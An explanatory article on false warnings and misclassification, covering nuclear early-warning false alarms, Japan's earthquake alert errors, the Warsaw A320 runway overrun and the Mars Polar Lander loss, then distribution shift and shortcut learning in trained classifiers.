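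Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running on NORAD's computers as a test, and its output somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. No one managed to reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of money. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), a memo from the following March, discusses further false events at NORAD and refers to verification testing, so the problem may have continued.

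The false warnings of June 1980 began in messages that NORAD sent continuously to other command centres so that the centres could tell the circuits were working. When nothing was happening, the messages gave the number of missiles as 000. On 28 May, a 46-cent chip apparently began to replace some of the zeros with a 2. The false counts lasted seconds that day and set off no alert, but they returned on 3 June.

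*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs that second episode from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m., SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. Later, displays reported 2,020 land-based missiles and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The alert lasted 33 minutes, and a similar one followed on 6 June, after NORAD restored its computers' earlier configuration to reproduce the error.

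Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain why one display showed six missiles on 6 June, or why another had briefly shown 9,000 on 28 May, though most accounts blame the chip alone. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told a surprised Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again when tested. The Pentagon also blamed "faulty message design", and NORAD changed the message format. After the second alarm, the military stopped using that computer system as its main source of missile warnings, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), a memo to the president.

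### A real rocket, and an alert without one

On 25 January 1995 a team of Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, off the northwestern coast of Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar near Murmansk detected it. The rocket's speed and flight pattern resembled, to the operators, those of a Trident, a missile carried by American submarines. A single Trident could plausibly have begun an attack, because a nuclear explosion at high altitude could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger strike.

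The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose officers activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. After about eight minutes of tracking, it was clear that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia. It fell near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch. The scientists had notified about thirty countries, including Russia, of the planned flight, but the Russian foreign ministry had not passed the notice on to the military.

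If the radar's label meant "large rocket in flight", it was correct. In that case, the only wrong label was "possible attack", which people added. Radar measures an object's position and speed, which aren't enough to establish why somebody launched it. Russia had a way to supply the reason for the launch, but it broke down because of an administrative failure.

On 13 January 2018, a Hawaii state employee sent the public a warning of an incoming missile. Ann Bisantz, who studies how people interact with machines, told the University at Buffalo (2018) that the alert system was at fault because it put the test option next to the live one and made the two work in similar ways. She spoke within days of the event, so her account of the cause is provisional. Whether the employee chose the wrong option or misunderstood a drill, no missile sensor had reported anything. Officials then required two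 people to send an alert and added a quick way to cancel one.

### Where the error entered

The table sets these five warnings beside the Soviet alarm of 1983.

| Warning | Was the signal real? | Was the equipment sound? | Where did the error enter? | What exposed it? | Would replacing a part have cured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Yes, radar echoes from the Moon | Apparently | In the processing, which did not exclude echoes from the Moon | The computer predicted no impacts | No |
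| NORAD, November 1979 | No, a simulated attack | Unclear, since nobody could reproduce the failure | Between the test software and the live displays | Sensors showed no launches | Probably not |
| NORAD, June 1980 | No | No, a chip had probably failed | In messages to other command centres | Sensors showed no launches | Probably, though the message format was also at fault |
| Oko, September 1983 | Very probably, sunlight | Probably, but the software may have been faulty | In the program that told launches from reflections | Petrov's judgement, and then the absence of missiles | No |
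| Russia, January 1995 | Yes, radar echoes from a rocket | Yes | In people's judgement of the rocket's purpose | The rocket flew away from Russia | No |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | No | Apparently, though its design invited mistakes | When an employee sent the alert | Officials knew of no attack | No |

The 1960 and 1983 alarms are the only ones in which apparently sound equipment detected a real signal and the system itself misclassified it. The 1960 alarm at Thule is the clearer case of misclassification without a fault, because the Moon was certainly there, the system labeled it falsely, and the requirement named other natural causes but apparently not the Moon. However, the overload McManus describes would count as a fault if the computer's designers had specified that it should cope with that many echoes.

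The column about parts shows why a self-test is of little use against this kind of error. A self-test checks whether a component behaves as specified. In 1980 it could have found the fault, at least while the chip was misbehaving, because a zero went in and a 2 came out. At Thule, the transmitter sent the right pulses and the receiver picked up genuine echoes, so a test of either would have correctly shown that it was working.

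McManus describes the monitoring consoles at Thule, where a green light meant that a component was normal, yellow that it was marginal and red that it had failed. He doesn't say what the lights showed on the night of the alarm, but an echo from the Moon would not by itself have changed them. The Moon Gater, which protected the radar against these echoes, routinely turned the lights yellow because it shifted the frequency and left the receivers slightly out of tune. The consoles therefore showed the radar in worse condition with this protection than without it.

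Tests with artificial missile tracks would not have revealed the problem either, because they can show that a system recognises missiles but not that it won't mistake other objects for them. Thule's crews ran countless simulated attacks, according to McManus.

Spare equipment also helps less when a detection system misclassifies something while working as designed, because an identical spare would make the same mistake. The satellites that caused false alarms at Thule also caused them at the second BMEWS site, in Alaska, which used the same kind of scanning radar. In 1980, by contrast, NORAD could switch to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which did not contain the suspect chip.

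A fault can also recur, as the chip's did when it appeared three times between 28 May and 6 June, but removing the faulty part should end it. Restoring equipment to its original specification does not prevent a misclassification that happened without a fault. The error returns when the Moon next rises through the beams, or when sun, cloud and satellite next line up. The 1995 warning could have recurred in much the same way, since another unannounced rocket would have looked just as suspicious. The remedy was to improve how Russia passed on launch notices.

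This dependence on outside conditions can make false warnings easier to predict, whereas the failures of 1979 and 1980 were hard to reproduce even with the equipment at hand. Astronomers can predict moonrise to the minute, so Thule's operators knew exactly when to switch on their filter. Few triggering conditions are so predictable, and a reflection from a particular bank of cloud is much harder to forecast.

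### How often did real signals start an alert?

Famous incidents are a poor guide to how common each kind of error is, because most alerts never become public. Podvig gives some figures for the American system in 1979 and 1980, taken from a report to the Senate by two of its members, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater.

When a sensor or display indicated a possible threat, officers at the main command centres held a telephone conference. The lowest level was a Missile Display Conference. The next, a Threat Assessment Conference, included more senior people and could lead to the launch of command aircraft. The highest, a Missile Attack Conference, would have included the president, but the military had never held one.

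There were about 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year at the lowest level. Hart and Goldwater report that an external physical signal set off all of the more than 3,000 held in the two years. Officers judged fewer than 100 of these events a year to be potentially threatening to North America. NORAD told the senators that computers or communications equipment produced false information only two or three times a year.

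At face value, the figures mean that real signals started at least 500 times as many conferences as there were known equipment errors. Officers spent far more time working out what real signals meant than dealing with broken parts, so it is plausible that misreading real signals was a more persistent problem than the fame of the 46-cent chip suggests.

Many of the 1,500 or more signals a year came from real launches, including missile tests and rockets carrying satellites, which a warning system is supposed to detect. If the system reported these as launches, it classified them correctly, even though no attack was under way. The Senate figures do not separate such launches from sunlight, satellites and other things that the system may have mistaken for a missile, so they do not show how many signals it misclassified.

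The smaller number does not measure misclassifications either. Officers may be right to label an unexplained launch "potentially threatening" until they know where it is going, so some of those 100 or so judgements were probably correct. The system could also have mistaken a reflection for a launch that officers then judged harmless, and the 100 would not include that misclassification.

The count of equipment errors is weak too. NORAD did not record such errors before June 1980, so "two or three" is an estimate, and Podvig notes that it is unclear who classified events as random failures, or how. The claim that every conference began with a physical signal also conflicts with his own chronology. Officers at the Pentagon held Missile Display Conferences on 3 and 6 June 1980, and both times the missile counts came from the faulty messages.

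Equipment errors are rare, but that doesn't make them less dangerous. On 3 June the sensors had detected nothing, yet the conference went up to the second level and one of the Pacific Command's aircraft took off. By contrast, most of the thousands of real signals in those two years never got beyond the first call.

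## How do fixed rules misread real signals outside missile warning?

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a missile-warning system failed to follow its rules or followed them and still produced a false result. Civilian agencies and accident investigators publish much more, often including the rule the system used. Their records cover Japanese warnings of strong earthquakes that did not happen, an airliner in Warsaw whose computers took nine seconds to register its landing, and a Mars probe that probably switched off its engines 40 metres above the ground.

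### Two earthquakes, one warning

An earthquake sends out fast but fairly weak P-waves, followed by slower S-waves that do most of the damage. Japan's early-warning system makes use of the gap between them. Seismometers detect the P-waves, and computers estimate where the earthquake began and how large it is, then forecast how strongly the ground will shake in each area. If the forecast reaches "lower 5" on the Japanese intensity scale, the Japan Meteorological Agency sends a warning to phones, radios and public loudspeakers. (Intensity describes the shaking at one place, while magnitude describes the size of the whole earthquake.)

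The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Limitations of the Earthquake Early Warning* lists accidents, lightning and device failure as possible causes of false warnings when the system uses data from only one seismometer. Combining data from several stations helps, but the system then needs a rule for deciding which detections belong to the same earthquake. *Application of the Japanese Earthquake Early Warning Method (IPF method)*, by Yamada, Chen and Tamaribuchi, describes the classical rule, which treats P-waves as coming from a single earthquake if they reach several stations within a certain short time.

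The proxy works when earthquakes are well separated. After the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 11 March 2011, aftershocks were so frequent that several often shook distant seismometers at nearly the same time. According to Tamaribuchi, who works at the agency, the system treated them as one large earthquake. Yamada and colleagues report 44 false warnings in one month. They count a warning as false if the highest intensity it forecast was at least two steps too high, so a real but much weaker earthquake could have triggered it. The system also missed some earthquakes because the ground was still shaking from one when the first waves of the next arrived.

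In the best-known case, at 11:02 a.m. on 5 January 2018, millions of people in and around Tokyo received phone alerts to prepare for strong shaking. The Japan Times (2018) reports that the agency had estimated a magnitude 6.4 earthquake off the coast of Ibaraki Prefecture, northeast of the capital. The actual earthquake there was magnitude 4.4. Another, of magnitude 3.9, struck Toyama Prefecture at almost the same moment, about 350 kilometres away according to Free Malaysia Today's *Two minor quakes ‘wrongly trigger’ Japan’s alert system* (2018). Both measured only 3 on the intensity scale. The agency explained that its system had processed the two as one event.

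Each whole step of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the two earthquakes together released about as much as a single earthquake of magnitude 4.5. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake releases more than 800 times that.

The overestimate probably came from using the wrong distance. Seismic waves weaken as they spread, so a system that estimates magnitude has to correct for each station's distance from the source. In a formula that Japanese seismologists have long used for shallow earthquakes, the correction is 1.73 times the logarithm of the distance. Suppose a station 20 kilometres from the Toyama earthquake recorded its waves, but the system attributed them to a source 350 kilometres away off Ibaraki. The correction would grow by a little over 2 units, turning a magnitude of 3.9 into about 6, even if every seismometer had measured the ground motion perfectly. The 20 kilometres is an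 invented figure, and the warning system's own formula may differ.

### Testing candidate sources

The agency's main fix is the integrated particle filter (IPF). Each "particle" is a candidate earthquake with a particular place, starting time and size. For each candidate, the method calculates when the waves should have reached each station and how strong they should have been there. It compares these predictions with the actual readings, keeps the candidates that fit best and tries variations on them. If no single candidate can explain all the detections, that suggests a second earthquake.

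According to Tamaribuchi, IPF's comparison uses the largest amplitude at each station as well as the arrival times. The classical rule ignored amplitude when grouping detections. IPF also uses two single-station techniques. The "B-delta" method estimates distance from how the first waves grow, and principal component analysis estimates their direction from how the ground moves.

Stations that have detected nothing also help distinguish two earthquakes from one. In January 2018, earthquakes in Toyama and Ibaraki began only about three seconds apart. Arrival times alone could not have ruled out a single source, because one earthquake halfway between the two areas would also have reached both within a few seconds of each other. But its P-waves would have taken nearly half a minute to get there, and every station in between would have detected them first, so a lack of detections at those stations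 is strong evidence for two earthquakes.

The agency had put IPF into service in December 2016, so the false warning of January 2018 came from the repaired system. It was apparently the first such warning since the change. Comparing one in 13 months with the earlier 44 in one month overstates the improvement, because aftershocks had become much rarer by the time IPF was in use. Replaying old recordings is a fairer test because both methods process the same waves. Tamaribuchi reports that IPF can avoid false alarms from concurrent earthquakes, including the aftershocks of 2011. Even this test somewhat favors IPF, because the researchers designed the method to handle those aftershocks.

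### Forecasting without a source

*The First-Year Operation of the Plum Algorithm* (2019) reports that the agency added a method called PLUM, short for "propagation of local undamped motion", on 22 March 2018. PLUM forecasts the shaking at a place from the shaking that seismometers within 30 kilometres have already measured, without estimating where an earthquake began or how large it is. It has no grouping step, so it cannot merge two earthquakes. On 5 January it would have based its forecast for Tokyo on nearby stations, where the ground was barely moving.

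*A feasibility study on the PLUM method with a dense observation network* reports that PLUM gives more robust forecasts than conventional methods for large, complex earthquakes and periods of intense activity. However, PLUM cannot give much more notice than the time S-waves take to cross 30 kilometres, which is less than nine seconds at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. A method that locates a distant source from its P-waves can give far more.

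The agency therefore runs both IPF and PLUM. Peng, Yamada and Wu explain in *Constructing new empirical envelope function and GMPE for estimating the seismic intensity* that IPF is generally faster but less accurate, and that the agency broadcasts whichever forecast is larger. This makes sense if the main worry is a missed earthquake, because PLUM can raise a forecast that IPF has set too low, but it can't lower one that IPF has set too high. If PLUM had been running under this policy on 5 January 2018, its correct low forecast would not have changed what the agency broadcast.

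Some false warnings therefore still get through. In 2020 an overstated magnitude set off another unnecessary alert in Tokyo, and BloombergQuint's *‘Overstated Magnitude’ Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge* quotes an agency official who conceded that such incidents reduce trust in the system. In *IPFx*, an article on an extended version of IPF, Yamada, Tamaribuchi and Wu also report that errors in estimating the source still caused false alarms in the system then in use. In *Toward a more robust P-wave-based PLUM algorithm*, Kodera (2025) describes work at the agency's research institute on a version of PLUM that uses P-waves, which should give people more warning time.

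### Was the Nevada alert the same kind of error?

On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to the preliminary explanation in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the system had combined data from five seismometers near the border with California. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned, and a fourth seismometer had itself malfunctioned. Only the fifth responded to a real signal, local noise in a built-up area.

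The Nevada alert was mostly a different kind of error, because four of its five inputs came from faulty equipment. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) reports that ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors before it issues an alert, so the noisy station could not have triggered one without the faulty equipment.

The case still somewhat resembles Japan's, because ShakeAlert also combined unrelated detections into one earthquake. Requiring four sensors protects against false alarms only if the sensors tend to fail independently, and the same communications problem affected three of these. USGS acknowledges that the software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient. It plans to change how the software recognises false triggers, so the remedy involves more than repairing the equipment.

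### Nine seconds on the runway at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. The captain who was supervising the flight and one of the 64 passengers died. This error was a miss, because the aircraft's computers failed to detect the landing while the crew were trying to brake.

Two of an A320's braking devices would be dangerous in flight. *Ground spoilers* are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. *Thrust reversers* turn the engines' thrust forwards. The aircraft therefore keeps both locked until its sensors indicate that it is on the ground. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, sets out the conditions:

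- the spoilers extend if both main landing legs carry at least 6,300 kilograms each, or if the wheels on both sides turn faster than 72 knots;
- the reversers open only if both main legs are under load;
- the wheel brakes work once the wheels on both sides exceed a certain fraction of a reference speed, which the brake computer calculates.

Every condition refers to both sides, but the aircraft landed unevenly. The crew had heard warnings of *windshear*, a sudden change of wind, and were flying faster than usual as a precaution. The pilot also banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right landing-gear leg touched down first and compressed. This gave the crew the false impression that both legs had landed.

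| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Speed over the ground (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main leg compresses |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheel touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Crew select full reverse thrust, but the reversers stay locked |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left main leg compresses and the locks release |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers are fully extended |
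| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reverse thrust reaches its maximum |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The left landing gear leg took so long to take the required load because the wings were still holding the aircraft up. Lift rises with the square of airspeed, and the aircraft touched down at an airspeed of about 152 knots, when about 130 would have been normal for its weight. The lift did not fall enough for both legs to take the required load until the aircraft had slowed to 136 knots. The spoilers exist partly to reduce this lift, but the rule kept them shut until the lift had already fallen that far without them.

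Meeting the wheel-speed condition would also have released the spoilers, and on a dry runway that might have happened, because a wheel rolling normally under an aircraft moving at 170 knots quickly passes 72 knots. But there was water on the runway, and the Main Commission concluded that the tyres were *aquaplaning*, or sliding on a film of water, probably from the start. A sliding tyre does not spin up properly, and a tyre with little weight on it is more likely to slide, so the light touchdown made both conditions harder to meet.

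The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left landing gear leg compressed. The investigators explain this inconsistently, writing in one passage that the brakes did not engage until the wheels reached 72 knots and in another that this condition did not apply to them.

### How much did the rule contribute?

The Main Commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions and actions after they learned of the windshear, rather than the rule. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes and that the operating manual gave too little information about landing distances.

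The crew had several clues that the landing was going wrong. The tower reported a wind of 25 kilometres an hour from 160 degrees, a headwind of about 9 knots on that runway. But the weather data reached the tower late, and a storm front was crossing the airport. The flight recorder showed an 18-knot tailwind at touchdown, over the aircraft's limit of 10. The crew could see the wind on their display and discussed it, but did not act on it. They had also switched off their weather radar. The investigators thought that abandoning the landing and going around was justified and still possible.

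Several other factors made matters worse. Three of the four main tyres were badly worn. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots in windshear, compared with 15 in Airbus's, and Lufthansa's tables did not show how much more runway the extra speed would require. The official description of the airport did not mention the embankment.

Between the compression of the left leg and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.9 metres per second every second. By a rough calculation, if it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have needed just under 2,000 metres and stopped about 40 metres before the end. That margin is too small to prove anything, but it suggests that the nine-second delay mattered a good deal. The excess speed also mattered, as the Main Commission estimated that it lengthened the ground run by around 40 percent.

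The error fits the definition of a fault-free misclassification fairly well. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and the locks followed the published logic. Yet the label was wrong for its purpose, which was to determine whether the crew could use their spoilers and reversers. An aircraft needs them when a main wheel and the nose wheel are on the runway and the crew is trying to stop. One could still argue that the label was true, because an aircraft whose wings carry much of its weight has not fully landed.

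### A touchdown signal stored too early

NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. Its antenna turned away from Earth before it entered the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the probable cause to how the software handled a brief signal from the landing legs.

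The lander was to come down on a parachute, unfold its three legs at about 1,500 metres and then descend on its engines. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that switched on when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down.

When a leg snapped into position, the jolt could briefly switch its sensor on. The movement was real, but contact with the ground had not caused it. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were "on". It was not supposed to use these data until the radar measured a height of 40 metres, when it also checked for faulty sensors. JPL describes the logic for a leg with a long enough jolt as follows.

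| Moment | Sensor reads | Stored touchdown | Result of sensor check | Effect on engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | Off | No | Not yet made | None |
| Leg unfolds and jolts | On, twice in a row | Yes | Not yet made | None, because the data are not yet in use |
| Leg settles | Off | Still yes | Not yet made | None |
| Radar measures 40 metres | Off | Still yes | Sensor is good | Shutdown |

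The software never cleared the stored touchdown signal after the sensor switched off. The lander would have reached 40 metres about a minute after its legs unfolded, and by then the sensor correctly indicated that there was no ground beneath it. The check for faulty sensors rejected any that were still on at 40 metres. This one was off, so it passed, which allowed the software to use the old signal. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 22 metres a second, or 50 miles an hour.

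Nobody can confirm that this happened, because the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence "compelling" but lists other plausible causes, including a loss of control, a micrometeoroid strike on the heat shield and a landing site too rough to survive.

In most ground tests, the jolt switched a sensor on for between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, and one under 10 never does. JPL's investigators worried that worn test legs might behave differently, so they looked at two tests in which engineers unfolded the legs of a sister lander, built for 2001, in a cold vacuum chamber. The longest signals were 26.5 milliseconds in one test and 25 in the other. Either would have stopped the engines early, since one such signal from any of the three legs is enough. An early shutdown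 is therefore very likely if the lander was still healthy when its final descent began, and the review board had "little doubt" about it.

### A sentence that went missing

Engineers knew about these signals well before the launch, because a test of a landing leg had revealed them on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, a group reviewed the touchdown software line by line without considering the signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about them, was not at the meeting.

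The written requirements had a related gap. The requirements for the whole spacecraft barred the software from using touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. This was meant to guard against false signals, but the text did not mention them or the unfolding of the legs. Another requirement was that the software start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the computer's workload steady. When engineers copied the requirements into the software specification, they left out the ban on using the data early. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) adds that no test plan required checking that the system was immune to brief signals.

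Engineers missed several chances to find the problem. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but an error in a wiring diagram had left the sensors wrongly connected. They fixed the wiring and pushed up on the feet to check the sensors, but did not unfold the legs again. In another test, the software correctly ignored a simulated sensor that was stuck on, which gave the engineers some confidence that the logic worked. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 experts listed an early touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but a description of the software's design and testing reassured them.

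An engineer discovered the problem by accident, after the earlier lander was lost. While testing the 2001 lander, the engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and let go. Later in the test, the engines shut down prematurely. The 2001 lander's programmers added one line of code that clears the stored touchdown before each new pair of readings.

Whether this counts as a fault depends on which document one takes as the specification. The spacecraft's requirements prohibited using the data early, so by that standard the software had an ordinary design error, and JPL's investigators call it an error. But the programmers worked from the software's own specification, which required a touchdown signal after two consecutive "on" readings from a good sensor and did not specify when the readings had to occur. The program met that specification, which makes this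 a borderline case of fault-free misclassification.

### Different gaps, different repairs

Japan's grouping rule could not produce the answer "two small earthquakes". The agency had to either allow more possible answers, as it did with IPF, or forecast shaking without first identifying the earthquakes, as it did with PLUM.

The A320's logic could identify a landing correctly, but it required more evidence than the Warsaw landing supplied. If it had required only one leg on the ground, or a much lower load, the spoilers would have opened sooner in Warsaw, but they would also be more likely to open in the air. A smoke alarm's threshold involves the same trade-off, except that here the false alarm, opening in the air, is the catastrophic error. The Main Commission recommended studying an emergency override, which would keep the rule but let the crew overrule it. An override would depend on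 the crew judging correctly whether they were on the ground, and in Warsaw they wrongly believed that both main legs had landed.

Changing the threshold would probably not have saved Mars Polar Lander. A 33-millisecond jolt can cover four readings, so the software would have had to wait for five in a row. That could take up to 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown, which is all the time allowed for stopping the engines. Clearing the old record would have added no delay.

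The three cases also differ in who knew about the missing condition. The 2011 aftershocks made the weakness of Japan's rule obvious, yet finding a reliable alternative took years of research. In Warsaw, windshear, crosswinds and wet runways were all familiar hazards, and the trouble came when they combined with a fast, one-sided touchdown. In the Mars case, one group of engineers had measured the signal two and a half years before the landing, and the fix was one line of code, but the people who wrote the software did not know they needed it.

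## Why do trained classifiers fail when conditions change?

People wrote every rule described so far, so investigators could read the rule and find what it had left out. In a trained classifier, a computer derives the rule from examples, which serve as the specification. If the examples omit a condition, nobody will find the gap by reading the code.

### What training does

Suppose engineers want a classifier that reports pneumonia from chest X-rays. They collect n images, x₁ to xₙ, each with a label y that is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. They also choose a formula h that turns an image into a score between 0 and 1. The usual choice is a neural network, which may have millions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A loss function L measures how far each score is from the correct label, and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average:

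average loss = [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

Statisticians call this *empirical risk minimisation*. The engineers then try the classifier on labelled examples that they held back. There is good theory behind this check. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, explain that a model's error on its training data is provably close to its true error if both kinds of data come from one fixed distribution. (A *distribution* specifies how often each combination of input and label occurs. The proof also needs enough examples for the complexity of the model.)

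The guarantee does not cover data from a different distribution. An X-ray from a hospital that supplied no training examples is not part of the sum above, so two networks with the same average loss may give it opposite labels, and training gives no reason to prefer either network.

Even within the training distribution, the guarantee covers only average error. If one X-ray in 200 shows an unusual implant and the network misclassifies all of them, its overall error rises by only half a percentage point.

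### Three ways for the data to change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training, P(x, y), and the one that the classifier meets in use. The joint distribution can be split into two factors in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given an image, and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given a label. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

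| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example for the pneumonia classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of images | P(y \| x) | The hospital starts to treat older patients |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each label is | P(x \| y) | Winter ends and pneumonia becomes rarer, but looks the same |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x), the label that an image should get | Often P(x) | Doctors start to count "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia |

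Terms vary between authors. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), for instance, calls a change in P(y) "subpopulation shift" and a change in P(x | y) "mechanism shift".

Covariate shift causes errors when the new images resemble too few training examples for the classifier to have learned the right rule for them. If the classifier's rule is still right for the new images, the shift does no harm.

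Label shift can make a classifier's alarms less reliable even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier detects 95 percent of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 57 percent of other patients, roughly as one network in the hospital study below did. About 46 percent of its alarms are correct when 34 percent of patients have pneumonia, but only about 2 percent are correct when 1.2 percent of patients have it.

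Under concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. A classifier trained on examples labelled under the old definition therefore learns the wrong rule, and adding more of those examples would not help.

### A limit on the damage

Ben-David and colleagues derived an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. They call the training distribution the *source* and the one in use the *target*. For a classifier h that chooses between two labels, the following holds with high probability:

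target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + c + λ

- The source error is how often h is wrong on data like its training data.
- The divergence d measures how different the two sets of inputs look to the family of classifiers that h belongs to. Take any two classifiers in the family and compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The largest such difference, doubled, is d. No labels are needed to estimate it.
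- The sampling term c allows for estimating d from a limited number of inputs.
- The joint error λ is the source error plus the target error of h*, the one classifier in the family that does best on both together.

The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on target data only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate on target data exceeds their rate on source data by at most ½d. On source data they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

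The result is an upper bound, which may be far above the actual error. The sampling term alone is 4√[(2V log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m], where m is the number of inputs from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and V is the "VC dimension", a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. With a million inputs from each distribution, a modest V of 100 and δ of 5 percent, this term is about 0.22. For a network with millions of weights, V is so large that the term exceeds 1, which puts the bound above 100 percent error, where it can't rule out any error rate.

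Engineers also cannot calculate λ without labels from the target, which they lack when they need the bound. Ben-David and colleagues accept this limitation. They assume no particular relation between source and target, so they can only compare a classifier with the best joint one and cannot guarantee a low error. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both the source and the target.

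A popular remedy transforms the inputs until source and target look alike, which reduces the divergence d. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that this may not be enough when no single classifier has a low error on both. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower limit on the joint error for any method of this kind.

Finally, estimating d requires a sample of target inputs, which engineers can collect from a new hospital but not from a condition nobody has thought of. Because the target error is again an average, a classifier can satisfy the bound and still be wrong every time a rare condition occurs.

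### Familiar conditions in unfamiliar combinations

Familiar conditions can also cause an error when they combine, as they did in Warsaw. A simple calculation shows why a large training set doesn't cover such combinations.

If 100 conditions, such as rain, glare or a dirty lens, each occur independently in 1 percent of images, the chance that an image has none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 percent. The chance that it has exactly one is 37.0 percent, and the chance that it has exactly two is 18.5 percent. The remaining images, about 8 percent, have three or more, so such images are quite common.

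But any particular set of three has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. A training set of a million images contains it once on average, and the chance that it never appears is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent.

| Conditions combined | Number of possible combinations | Average appearances of each in a million images | Share that never appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 100 | Practically none |
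| 3 | 161,700 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 0.01 | 99% |

About 60,000 triples are therefore missing from the training set. Each is very rare, but there are so many that roughly 4 percent of new images would contain at least one of them.

With ten times as much data, only about seven combinations of three conditions would be missing, but 90 percent of the combinations of four would still be missing. Each condition added to the combinations multiplies the data needed for the same coverage by 100.

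Real conditions are not independent or equally common. Snow and ice occur together, which makes some combinations more frequent and others rarer. A combination missing from the training data also does not always cause an error. A network that works in rain and in glare may well work in both at once, if one does not change the effect of the other. The calculation shows how much a classifier has to extrapolate, but not how well it does so.

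Rare combinations are also hard to test for. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the rarest groups had only two validation examples each. Researchers who try many settings and keep the best may select a model that got both examples right by luck. Models scored significantly higher on the validation data than on the final test.

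### Shortcuts

Training can also fail more systematically, when a classifier learns shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines these as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Typically, the classifier relies on a feature that merely accompanied the label in the training data, so it might recognise cows partly by the grass beneath them.

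A shortcut is a proxy, like the particles a smoke alarm detects, except that no engineer chose it. An input's features can be divided into *core* features, whose relation to the label stays the same when conditions change, and *spurious* features, whose relation to the label does not. A classifier trained to minimize average loss can rely on either kind. If grass appears behind 95 percent of the cows in the training data and is easier to detect than a cow's shape, a rule based on grass reduces the loss quickly.

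The problem is worse if grass appears behind every cow, because no example contradicts the shortcut. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes this extreme case, in which certain combinations of feature and label are absent from the training data. The rules "detect cows" and "detect grass" then fit the examples equally well, and identifying the intended rule requires knowledge from outside the data.

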